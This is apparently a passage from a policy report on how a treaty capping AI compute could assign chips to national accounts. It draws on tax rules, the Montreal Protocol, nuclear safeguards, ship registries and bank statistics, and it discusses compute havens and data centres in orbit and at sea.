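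The OECD worked out its position on servers in drafts such as *The Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (2000). San José State University's *OECD PE* summarises an earlier draft. A website alone can't be a permanent establishment, because it isn't tangible. Computer equipment can be one even if nobody works on site, but it must stay in one place for a "sufficient period of time". Under the commentary that the OECD adopted, the company must also have the server at its disposal, for example by owning or leasing it and operating it, so paying another firm to host a website isn't enough. The server must also do a core part of the company's business, not just something preparatory such as storing backup copies.

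The Singapore subsidiary in the example hall would almost certainly have a permanent establishment in Malaysia, because it owns and operates the servers and its business is renting them out. The Chinese lab probably has none if it sends jobs to a cloud service, but if it leases particular servers and runs them itself, Malaysia could argue that it has one too.

Officials would then have to decide how much of the company's profit arose in Johor. A hall with few staff may get only a small share, since engineers and managers elsewhere wrote the software and signed the contracts. Counting chips by location avoids this second step.

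### Moving profit on paper

Tax law treats each subsidiary in a group as a separate company. When one sells to another, it must charge the "arm's-length" price that unrelated companies would have agreed. Officials can look up that price for a tonne of steel, but usually not for the right to use a search algorithm that nobody else sells. A group can therefore put its patents in a subsidiary in a tax haven and have its other subsidiaries pay it large royalties. In 2017 Google moved nearly €20 billion through a Dutch company to Bermuda, which then had no corporate income tax. The engineers and customers stayed where they were, just as the chips would if the example hall's owner sold them and leased them back.

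The best-known estimate of how much profit companies shift is by Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023). They found that multinationals moved 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens in 2015, or more than $600 billion. They counted foreign-owned firms' profits as shifted to the extent that their ratio of profits to wages exceeded that of local firms. In most countries, foreign-owned firms made around 30 to 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, much like local firms, but in Ireland they made about $8.

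Other economists think such estimates are far too high. Blouin and Robinson argued that the American data behind several of them count some profits twice, once in the subsidiary that earned them and again in the holding company that owns it. Their correction cut one estimate of the loss to the US Treasury from at least 30% of corporate tax revenue to under 10%. Tørsløv and colleagues replied that their own figures come from data without this problem. The dispute is unresolved, even though the companies publish audited accounts. Double counting should be easier to correct for chips, because they have serial numbers.

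### Customers without premises

Companies can now sell advertising, software and cloud computing in a country without any office or server there. Hebous and colleagues give the example of an advertiser in one country that pays a platform in a second to show an advertisement to people in a third. Under the traditional rules, the third country usually can't tax any of the platform's profit, even though the audience is there.

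In 2021 most of the world's governments agreed on a plan to give such countries a share. Under "Amount A", the main part of Pillar One, the old rules would still apply to a group with more than €20 billion of revenue for profit up to 10% of that revenue. Countries where the group has customers could tax 25% of the remaining profit, divided in proportion to sales. Suppose a cloud company has €100 billion of revenue and €30 billion of profit. The first €10 billion of profit would stay under the old rules, and the market countries could tax a quarter of the other €20 billion, or €5 billion. A country with 8% of the sales could tax €400 million of profit.

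Amount A would have applied to fewer than 100 groups and moved less than 2% of global profits, according to Hebous and colleagues. Negotiators released a treaty text in October 2023 (EY, *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A*, 2023), but it has not entered into force. The treaty needed ratification by at least 30 states that were together home to at least 60% of the affected groups, which was impossible without the United States. In July 2026, Hebous and colleagues described the plan as stalled.

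Several governments had already introduced digital services taxes, which take a percentage of a company's revenue from local users. Britain charges 2% on search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The tax applies only to groups with at least £500 million of worldwide revenue from these services, including more than £25 million from British users. In its first year 18 groups paid it, and five of them paid about 90% of the total. *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), by CCIA, a technology lobby group that opposes these taxes, estimates that they raised about $3.6 billion in Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria in 2025. It is less clear who bears the cost. A French government assessment expected the targeted internet companies to bear only about 5% of it, with consumers and business customers paying the rest through higher prices.

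Amount A would have replaced these taxes, so its failure leaves them in place. In June 2026 President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that tax American technology firms, and in August Britain signalled that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). By contrast, an EU budget proposal of 21 November includes a 3% EU-wide tax, which the European Commission expects to raise about €5.9 billion a year (Stanciuc, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*, 2026). Member states haven't agreed to it, and Ireland's EU affairs minister promised on 2 December to oppose it (Euronews, *EU budget talks*, 2026).

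### A minimum tax with a backstop

The other half of the 2021 agreement, Pillar Two, leaves countries free to set their own tax rates but makes low ones less useful to companies. It applies to groups with at least €750 million of revenue and sets a minimum rate of 15% in each country. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven and pays €5 million of tax there. It is €10 million short (ignoring an allowance for staff and physical assets), and up to three kinds of country can collect the difference:

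1. The haven itself can, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's ultimate parent can.
3. If that country doesn't either, other participating countries where the group operates can. They divide the €10 million by their shares of the group's employees and physical assets, with equal weight on each.

A tax haven can't protect a company by declining to collect the tax, because another country will collect it instead. The haven therefore has a good reason to collect the tax itself. The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia announced a domestic top-up tax in November, to start in 2027.

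The United States never adopted these rules. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on countries that used them against American companies, but dropped it in 2025 after a deal among the G7 countries. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the wider group of governments put that deal into effect in January 2026 by exempting multinationals with an American ultimate parent from the second and third steps, on the grounds that US law already taxes their foreign profits robustly. However, the American minimum tax on foreign profits averages across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low ones in a tax haven.

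The exemption covers financial years from the start of 2026, and at its launch only the United States qualified, as RSM notes. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) adds that domestic top-up taxes still apply and that governments will review the arrangement by 2029. Governments are still writing the exemption into national law, and Sweden's parliament approved its version on 25 November.

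A compute treaty could copy the order of claims. A chip would count toward the host country's total or, if the host had not joined, toward that of the country where the owner's ultimate parent is based. If that country had not joined either, the chip would count toward the totals of the parties whose companies rented it. No state could then keep chips from being counted by refusing to sign, although the parties would still need to find them. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so the second step would do little if the United States negotiated an exemption similar to the one it has in taxation.

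### Dividing a firm by formula

A group's internal prices stop mattering if governments add up its whole profit and use a formula to divide the total among themselves. American states do this with companies that operate across the country. The traditional formula gives equal weight to a state's share of the company's property, payroll and sales, so a company gains nothing by moving its patents to a subsidiary in another state. But hiring people in a state raises a company's tax there, and most states have switched to a formula based on sales alone to attract employers.

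For chips, the three factors could be location, headquarters and customers:

Country's account = total H100e × (a × share located there + b × headquarters share + c × share of chip-hours sold to its customers)

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and the headquarters share is 100% for the company's home country and zero for all others. Suppose an American hyperscaler owns 1.2 million H100e, with 60% in the United States, 30% in Malaysia and 10% in Germany. American customers use 40% of the chip-hours, Germans 35%, Chinese companies 20% and Malaysians 5%.

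| Weights | United States | Malaysia | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 720,000 | 360,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| Headquarters only | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers only | 480,000 | 60,000 | 420,000 | 240,000 |
| One third each | 800,000 | 140,000 | 180,000 | 80,000 |
| 60% location, 20% each for the others | 768,000 | 228,000 | 156,000 | 48,000 |
| 60% headquarters, 20% each for the others | 960,000 | 84,000 | 108,000 | 48,000 |
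| 60% customers, 20% each for the others | 672,000 | 108,000 | 276,000 | 144,000 |

*One hyperscaler's chips divided by formula, in H100e.*

Under a cap, a country gains from a smaller account. Of the three uneven formulas, the United States would want the one that gives the most weight to customers, while Malaysia and Germany would want the one that gives the most weight to headquarters. China would accept any formula with a low weight on customers. There is no technical way to settle which weights are right, so the result would depend on bargaining.

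The parties would also have to use the same weights. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let Iowa use sales alone to calculate its share of an Illinois animal-feed company's profit, although Illinois used a three-factor formula, so both states could tax some of the same profit. If each of the four countries chose whichever of the uneven formulas gave it the largest share of the hyperscaler's profit, together they would tax 134% of it. Under caps, if each instead chose the formula that gave it the fewest chips, 288,000 of the 1.2 million would not be counted for any country.

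A formula also doesn't fully prevent relabelling. With equal weights, moving the headquarters to Singapore would cut the American count by 400,000 H100e even if no chips moved.

### Where chips differ from profit

Governments can split a dollar of profit in any proportion, and each can spend its share. But a chip normally works for one customer at a time, and whoever seizes it gets the whole chip. With equal weights, Malaysia would be credited with 140,000 H100e, but a Malaysian government that seized the data centres would have all 360,000 there. China would be credited with 80,000, although its companies use 240,000 in normal times and would have none if the hyperscaler cancelled their contracts. An inspector could check the inputs to the formula but couldn't confirm the 140,000 by counting chips in Malaysia.

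Tax authorities can also easily correct a wrong division of a firm by refunding the money later with interest. A formula would therefore work better for sharing the costs of a compute agreement than for counting chips toward its caps. If inspections cost $500 million a year, the parties could divide the bill by the location of chips, headquarters and customers. A mistake in the weights would make some parties overpay, but it would not mislead anyone about who could train a large model.

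## Can countries outside an agreement become compute havens?

A compute haven is a country where companies can place or rent chips without those chips counting toward another country's cap. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares such countries to tax havens and argues that other states would refuse to sell them chips. How much a haven could undermine a cap depends partly on the counting rule, but more on whether anyone supplies it with chips.

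### How a cap leaks

Suppose two countries, A and B, have each accepted a cap of 100 units of compute and reached it. A third country, N, hasn't joined the agreement and has no chips yet. Factories make another 120 units, and companies want to install them in N in four batches of 30.

| Owner and user of the 30 units in N | Location rule | Ownership rule | User rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cloud company, for a lab from A | Escapes | Counts for A | Counts for A |
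| N's company, for a lab from A | Escapes | Escapes | Counts for A |
| A's cloud company, for customers in N | Escapes | Counts for A | Escapes |
| N's company, for customers in N | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| **World total** | **320** | **260** | **260** |

*A cap with one country outside it. A has no room left, so any batch that counts for A cannot go ahead.*

Under the location rule, the world total ends up 60% above the 200 units the parties agreed on, although neither party has exceeded its cap. The ownership and user rules each stop half of the new chips. If a chip counted whenever its owner or its user came from a party, only the last batch would fall outside the caps and the total would be 230.

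These are best cases, because companies would look for a way around whichever rule applied. Under the ownership rule, A's cloud company could sell its chips to a company in N and lease them back, which would bring the total back up to 320. Under the user rule, a lab from A could rent through a front company in N or move its headquarters there.

The factories would also still have the blocked chips to sell, and N's own companies would be the obvious buyers. If those companies had enough money, the total would reach 320 under every rule, so the counting rule would affect who had the chips in N but not how many there were.

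The chips that N's companies own and N's customers use matter little if the agreement is only about the balance between A and B, but a great deal if it is meant to prevent very large training runs, because a lab in N could carry out such a run, perhaps with researchers who had left A. Only the control basis could assign these chips to A, and only if they needed regular authorisation from a supplier in A.

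If Malaysia were the only country outside an agreement, a count by location would miss the whole example hall, while a count by ultimate parent would miss none of it. A count by user would miss only the 4,000 H100e that Malaysian firms use.

### What makes a good haven?

A haven needs land, a lot of electricity, and either its own capital or foreign investors. A million H100e would draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, adds political neutrality to these requirements, since South-East Asia appealed partly because it would do business with both Washington and Beijing. A government that kept no register of chips or customers would attract companies with something to hide, though banks and insurers might stay away.

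A country can also become a compute haven without meaning to. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s, or roughly 37,000 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Japan is a close American ally with good records, and the deal was legal at the time. If chips were counted by location, these would still fall outside China's cap.

### Who would supply the chips?

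N can't fill its data centres unless someone sells it chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled items in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five countries joined an agreement and refused to sell to non-parties, a new haven would have few other places to buy chips. It would also need spare parts. Satellites could probably spot any data centre above about 10 megawatts.

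Belfield also argues that countries can't stockpile chips, because each generation is soon out of date. This is true only while everyone else's compute keeps growing. If the agreement froze the parties' totals, a haven's old chips would hold their value, just as seized chips would.

China is the main exception to the supply limit because it makes some of its own chips. In September 2024, Belfield thought a Chinese supply chain independent of foreign equipment was years if not decades away. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China include 904,000 H100e produced domestically, about 4.5% of the world's stock. That would fill 90 halls like the one in Johor, but it is less than a fifth of what the planned Emirati campus would hold.

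So far, Chinese factories seem to have had few AI chips to spare. Chinese companies rented about a million H100e abroad, more than those factories had made. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but soon withdrew the remark.

A cap on China could change this. If Chinese factories kept expanding after China reached its cap, they would make chips that nobody could install in China, and non-parties would be likely buyers. China would therefore have to accept limits on its chip exports as well as on its own stock. If China stayed outside the agreement, it would be the largest non-party and could supply others. Even then, the supply limit would probably prevent a haven with millions of H100e for some years, but not one with tens of thousands.

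A haven could also try to make its own chips. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two MIRI researchers, has a draft treaty that is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. This is because, according to its notes, chips last only a few years, while a country that built factories as a member and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer. Designing chips and ordering them from a foreign factory would be easier than building a factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules on such orders in November 2026 to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

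### Trade bans: the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs and stop offering new subsidies or loan guarantees for such exports. The parties could exempt a non-party that met the same limits and submitted data to prove it.

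OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes an accounting rule that would suit chips well. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. If the same rule applied to chips, the party that exported the 120 units to N would have to count all of them as its own, including those that N's companies bought for N's customers. A treaty would need to specify which country was the exporter, since an American company often designs a chip that a Taiwanese one makes.

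The parties also banned imports of refrigerators, aerosols and other listed products containing CFCs from non-parties. They considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts advised against it in 1993, because residues were undetectable in some products and very expensive to find in others. Answers from an AI model would be just as hard to trace to the chips that produced them.

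The Montreal Protocol was a success by most measures. By late 1997 it had 163 parties, and the 24 countries outside it had about 120 million people in total and no significant CFC producers. Very few companies had moved CFC production to escape the controls. South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules helped. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it might have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mostly products that the restrictions might have covered, and it joined in 1992.

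Money also helped achieve this. Very few developing countries besides Mexico joined until the parties agreed in 1990 to pay the extra costs of compliance. India and China had made clear that they would not join without that money. The fund for these costs had $240 million for 1991 to 1993 and more than $500 million for each of the next two three-year periods. According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about which aim of the trade rules had mattered more.

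Poorer countries still bore some costs. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, although firms that switched to CFC-free technology sold more. The fund also gave some countries a reason to acquire CFC factories so that they could claim compensation for closing them. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year.

An agreement on AI chips would be harder to negotiate than the Montreal Protocol, because a country that gave up the chips would have nothing comparable to switch to. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheaper than expected, so a country could join the protocol and keep making refrigerators.

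### Conditions on sales: nuclear suppliers

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under international inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which leading exporters formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, went further in 1992, when its members agreed to supply such a state only if it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities.

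Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency found that they met its safeguards. This is milder than the Montreal bans because states that accept oversight can keep buying chips.

Nuclear controls have a mixed record. Most countries accepted inspections, and only a few have built nuclear weapons since 1970. But Pakistan obtained enrichment technology through a secret network of suppliers, and India built a weapon without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Export restrictions contributed to uranium shortages at India's power reactors in the 2000s, so some of the harm fell on its electricity users. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from these restrictions, although India still hadn't joined the treaty or opened its military sites to inspectors. A large country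 that stays outside a chip agreement for long enough may therefore be able to get chips anyway.

Compute inspections would let A and B count N's chips, but would not limit how many N had. In the model, the total could still reach 320. Suppliers would have to add a quantity limit, which would in effect impose a cap that N had never agreed to.

### Checks in port: flags of convenience

Shipping has a long history of havens. Owners can register a ship in a country they have little connection with, such as Panama or Liberia, to save on taxes and wages. Critics call this a flag of convenience. The countries that register ships are supposed to enforce safety rules on board, but some do so poorly.

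Other countries respond by inspecting ships in their own ports. The main convention on pollution from ships, MARPOL, requires its parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. Fourteen European maritime authorities began coordinating their inspections in 1982, and they can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied Swedish records and found in 2008 that ships had far fewer faults at their next inspection.

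Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands still earn fees from registering foreign ships, and their registries hold more than 40% of the world's fleet by carrying capacity. Some of the worst ships avoid strict ports, as do many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil.

Unlike a ship, a data centre never enters a foreign port where it could be inspected, but a company in N that wants customers in A or B needs access to their markets and banks. The parties could require the company to open its data centre to inspectors before granting that access. This would not cover chips that serve only customers in N, or chips that N's government uses to train a model for itself.

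### The American warning of November 2026

Under the US rule on remote access, which doesn't depend on an agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor for "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider penalties for them. These include import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system. People and companies involved in evasion could also lose access to American goods.

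The rule's summary gives no test for what counts as tolerating evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the rule gives no country-by-country evidence that these five pose a higher risk of diversion. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, non-parties knew which limits they had to meet.

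Host governments reacted quickly. The day before the rule took effect, CNA reported Malaysia's position in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A Singapore government spokesperson said the country does not condone companies that use their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It is too early to know whether evasion has fallen.

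The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the exemption for companies with American headquarters could give US cloud firms an advantage over other operators in Thailand. That would make the host country more dependent on foreign companies, when many governments want data centres to make them less dependent.

| Remedy | What N must do | Effect on chips that N's companies own and N's customers use |
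|---|---|---|
| Montreal-style trade rules | Join, or meet the same limits and report | Nobody may supply them; any that a party does ship stay on its account |
| Nuclear-style conditions | Accept inspections | N may buy them, but inspectors can count them |
| Port-style checks | Meet the parties' standards to reach their customers | None |
| American warning | Satisfy Washington that it does not tolerate evasion | Depends on Washington |

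*Four remedies applied to the country outside the agreement.*

### Is it fair to shut countries out?

Governments outside an agreement may want data centres for tax revenue and jobs, or so that local firms and universities don't depend on a foreign supplier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* objected to the American quotas of 2025 because the AI ambitions of Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE all depended on getting more compute. CSIS also warned that restrictions could push such countries towards an alternative set of AI technologies led by China. Belfield accepts that critics could attack a chip agreement, as they have attacked the nuclear treaty, for allowing only some states to have a dangerous capability.

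One reply is that controls would leave phones, cars and ordinary servers alone, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate Belfield cites. But this doesn't fully meet the objection, because an AI industry needs those few chips. A better reply is that American export controls already restrict these countries, and an agreement would at least give them a known way to qualify. Belfield's proposed agency would also have a duty to share the benefits of AI.

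The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person ten extra years to phase them out. A compute agreement could similarly let countries expand their compute to a set number of H100e per person. If the limit were the world average at the end of 2025, about 2.5 H100e for every 1,000 people, India could have about 3.6 million and Malaysia about 86,000. The UAE could have only about 27,000, while its planned campus would hold 4.7 million.

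An allowance of this kind would help countries that want compute for their own people, but it would do little for those that want to make a business of hosting other people's chips. That limit seems reasonable, because the hosting business is what creates a haven. But investors have put nearly $100 billion into Malaysia's data centres since 2021, according to CNA, and a government that had planned around such investment would expect something in return. Such a government would also have to rely on foreign suppliers for any compute above its allowance, and they could stop supplying it.

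### Data centres in orbit

A satellite has no host state. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and going into space doesn't change who owns it. Counting by ownership or use would therefore work as it does on Earth. A count by location would use the state of registry instead, and N could register satellites for foreign companies much as Liberia registers ships.

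Few companies could launch a compute haven into orbit. Under space law, a state from whose territory a satellite is launched also counts as a launching state, even if another state registers the satellite. Parties to the agreement could refuse to launch any satellite whose chips were not counted for any country. Inspectors would have to count the chips before launch, since they could hardly do so afterwards.

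Projects to run AI chips in orbit are still tiny. The American start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025 and raised another $250 million in its latest funding (Jewett 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own AI chips, which can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down (Maxwell 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). Tests suggest that the chips would be reliable enough in space for inference, but not for training runs that use thousands of them for months. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027.

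SpaceX has far larger plans. On 25 November, the US government authorised it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The first should follow in 2027, each with an average of about 120 kilowatts for computing (Griessel, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, 2026). At 945 H100e per megawatt, that is about 113 H100e per satellite, so 88 satellites would match the example hall. A million would hold more than five times the world's stock at the end of 2025, though nobody has yet shown that one works at this power. If the United States registers them, they will count as American by registry as well as by owner.

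### Data centres at sea

The law of the sea gives a coastal state full sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its shore, and jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state. Under a location rule, a data centre on a ship there could therefore count toward the total of Panama or Liberia if the ship were registered in that country, which would create the same flag-of-convenience problem that exists in shipping.

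The projects so far are close to land, so they don't raise this question. Microsoft ended its underwater trial off Scotland in 2020. China has an underwater data centre off Hainan and finished building another off Shanghai in 2025. Both would count for China. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans to convert a ship into a floating data centre by 2027, but it would be moored in port and could draw its power from land.

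A data centre on a ship in mid-ocean would have to generate its own electricity and send its data by satellite, so a large one would be expensive and easy to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries might agree not to put data centres in submarines or bunkers, where rivals could neither see nor easily destroy them. Chips on a navy's submarine would be harder to find than chips on a ship, but it would be easy to decide whose they were, because the submarine belongs to the state that runs it.

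## Can one chip be entered on more than one national account?

Negotiators can enter the same chip on more than one national account. The example hall can be on Malaysia's account because of its location and on the American account because of its owner, and both entries are correct. Entering the hall twice is an error only if somebody adds the accounts together. Banks and nuclear regulators have kept overlapping accounts like these for decades.

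### Bank loans by place and by parent

The Bank for International Settlements (2024), which serves central banks, gives the example of a German bank whose London office lends to a borrower in Brazil. One set of statistics counts the loan under Britain because the office is there, and another counts it under Germany because the bank is German. Since 2013, a combined set has recorded the office's location, the bank's nationality and the borrower's country together, so statisticians can calculate either total from the same entries.

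Totals by location and by nationality can differ widely. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (McGuire, von Peter and Zhu, 2024) explains that the Cayman Islands are a much smaller lender by nationality than by location because foreign banks do most of the cross-border business there. China shows a similar effect on the borrowing side. A later article in the series, *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2026), reports that over 40% of cross-border bank credit to mainland China comes from Chinese banks' offices in outside financial centres, mainly Hong Kong. This credit counts as foreign lending to China by location, but as Chinese banks lending to Chinese borrowers by nationality.

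Both totals are correct, but they serve different purposes. McGuire and colleagues recommend counting by location to trace where money goes, and by nationality to work out who bears the risk if a country's borrowers can't pay. The size of the gap between the totals depends on how companies organise themselves. Hardy, McGuire and von Peter (2024) found that Japanese and German banks make most of their foreign loans from their home offices, while Spanish banks do much more of their foreign business through offices in the borrower's country. American cloud companies with data halls in Johor or Abu Dhabi are more like the Spanish banks.

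Malaysia already keeps both kinds of account for its banks. It joined the nationality-based statistics in 2025, with foreign claims of just under $200 billion, according to the Bank for International Settlements. But each banking group has a home supervisor that can demand its figures, and the group normally takes the nationality of its supervisor's country. Investment funds have no equivalent supervisor, and there are no comprehensive statistics on them by nationality. Cloud companies are in the same position, so a treaty would have to give some authority in each country the power to demand their records.

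### Uranium that several countries keep track of

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material where it is. Supplier countries can also attach conditions, such as a ban on military use, that stay with the material when it moves abroad and make it "obligated" material. *Nuclear Material* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes uranium mined in Australia and processed with Canadian, European and Japanese technology. By the time it reaches an American reactor, it may carry obligations to all four partners. A 100-tonne batch would then be entered in full on four partners' accounts, although the reactor's owner has only 100 tonnes.

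US nuclear record-keepers avoid confusion by giving each combination of partners its own code. An older edition of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Obligation Codes* has a single code for material with obligations to Australia, Canada, the European Union's nuclear body, Japan and a centrifuge enrichment programme. The material therefore appears once in the inventory, under a code that covers all five obligations.

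In *Output 1.3*, Australia's safeguards office (ASNO) accounted for 229,293 tonnes of Australian-obligated nuclear material abroad at the end of 2021. ASNO notifies the receiving country of each uranium shipment, and that country confirms its arrival. After that, ASNO relies heavily on reports from its partners. US reports to Australia, Canada and Europe give national totals without naming facilities, which gives companies some privacy but leaves the supplier less to check.

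Japan's plutonium accounts are simpler. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, puts the stock at 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. When Japan recently brought back some of its foreign plutonium as reactor fuel, the domestic figure rose by about 1.3 tonnes, the foreign figure fell by the same amount, and the total stayed at 44.4 tonnes. An American chip account could similarly list chips in Texas and Johor separately.

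Facilities can also swap obligations without moving any uranium. Suppose plant A has 10 tonnes with an Australian obligation and plant B has 10 tonnes with none. They swap the obligation on 4 tonnes, and both file the same details with the national database. Plant A now has 6 obligated tonnes and plant B has 4, so Australia's total is still 10.

GAO counted 817 such swaps in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015. Commercial facilities made 802 of them, mostly to supply customers who wanted uranium with particular obligations and to avoid the cost and risk of transport. Some swaps freed uranium from its obligations so that it could fuel reactors making tritium for nuclear weapons. Uranium that arrived with a peaceful-use condition could therefore be used for a military purpose, as long as an equal amount elsewhere took on the condition.

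Swapping national labels is tolerable for uranium because one tonne can replace another of the same type, but it would be a bad idea for chips. If an American company could swap labels between a data hall in Texas and one in Johor, every country's total would stay the same, but the accounts would no longer show which chips Malaysia could seize.

Some facilities in the database also swapped away more material than they physically had and carried negative balances for long periods. A chip register could have the same problem, so it should reject any entry that exceeds the number of chips at the site.

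### Five ways to combine the bases

Treaty drafters could combine location, ownership, control and use in at least five ways. The details below for the example hall are assumptions, and drafters could choose others in a real treaty.

- One rule with exceptions. Chips count by location, except that chips a foreign company reserves for a year or more count for that company's country. The Chinese lab has such a contract.
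- Separate host and owner accounts. Each country has one cap for chips on its territory and another for chips its companies own, similar to the two ceilings for tanks in the 1999 European agreement.
- Every state with a claim. A chip counts in full for the host, the owner's place of incorporation, the ultimate parent's country, the operator's country and the tenant's country, but only once for each country.
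- The strongest claim only. A chip counts for the operator's home country. If that country is not a party, it counts for the host, and if the host isn't one either, for the tenant's country.
- A percentage split. Location, ultimate parent and use each determine a third of the count.

| Rule | Malaysia | Singapore | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, except long foreign rentals | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
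| Host account | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Owner account | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Every state with a claim | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Strongest claim only | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Split by thirds | 4,667 | 0 | 3,333 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

*The example hall under five combined rules, in H100e. The host and owner accounts belong to one rule.*

Under the split, Malaysia gets a third of 10,000 for location and a third of 4,000 for use. The United States gets a third of 10,000 as the parent's country, and China gets a third of 6,000 for use. Different weights would give different results, as with the tax formulas.

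If each chip is counted for every country with a claim to it, the national counts add up to 3.6 times the real stock. The multiple differs between data halls, so dividing the sum by a fixed number would not give the world total. For example, chips in an American company's hall in Texas with only American tenants would be counted once.

Host and owner accounts exceed the real stock only if someone adds the two kinds together. Comparing them can reveal missing chips, because the two totals should match if every country were a party. If hosts declared 20 million H100e and owners declared only 17 million, inspectors would know that 3 million had no declared owner, or that some hosts had declared too many.

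When a hall counts against two caps, the cap with less room limits its size. If Malaysia had room for 30,000 H100e on its host account and the United States had room for 8,000 on its owner account, the company could install only 8,000 in Johor. As with the tank ceilings, the Chinese lab's use would not count for China.

An exception can leave a chip uncounted if it removes the chip from one account before another country accepts it. If China hadn't joined, for example, the first rule would let Malaysia take the lab's 6,000 H100e off its account, and no party would have to count them. The exception should therefore apply only when the tenant's country is a party.

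### What a shared register would need

All these rules could use the same register, with one line for each group of chips. A treaty body could total the lines by host, owner or tenant without entering any chip twice in the inventory.

| Field | Entry for the example hall | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and chips | Johor; 10,000 H100e, with models and serial numbers | Inspectors, the electricity company and the chipmaker |
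| Owner | The Singapore subsidiary | The seller of the chips, and any lender with a claim on them |
| Ultimate parent | The US cloud company | Auditors of the group's accounts, company registries and the US government |
| Operator | The Singapore subsidiary | The building's owner, and inspectors who ask the operator to pause a rack |
| Large tenants | The Chinese lab, with 52.6 million chip-hours a year | The lab, the Chinese government and the operator's bills |

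*A possible register entry and independent checks on it.*

If the register named only tenants who use more than 1,000 H100e on average, it would also need a line for the combined use of smaller tenants. The Malaysian firms in the hall might each be too small to name, but their 4,000 H100e still has to appear as Malaysian use. Otherwise the operator could hide a large customer by leaving it off the list.

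The best confirmation of an entry comes from someone who would lose money or gain nothing if it were false. For example, a bank that lends against the chips wants to know where they are and who legally owns them. Matching paperwork from a buyer and a seller is weaker evidence, because they may agree on a false name if both want the deal to go through.

Companies would not want rivals to know who their customers are. The treaty body could keep the entries confidential and publish only national totals, as the US does in its reports to uranium suppliers. However, governments that distrust the body would want to check a random sample of entries against the data halls.

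### Scores on the five tests

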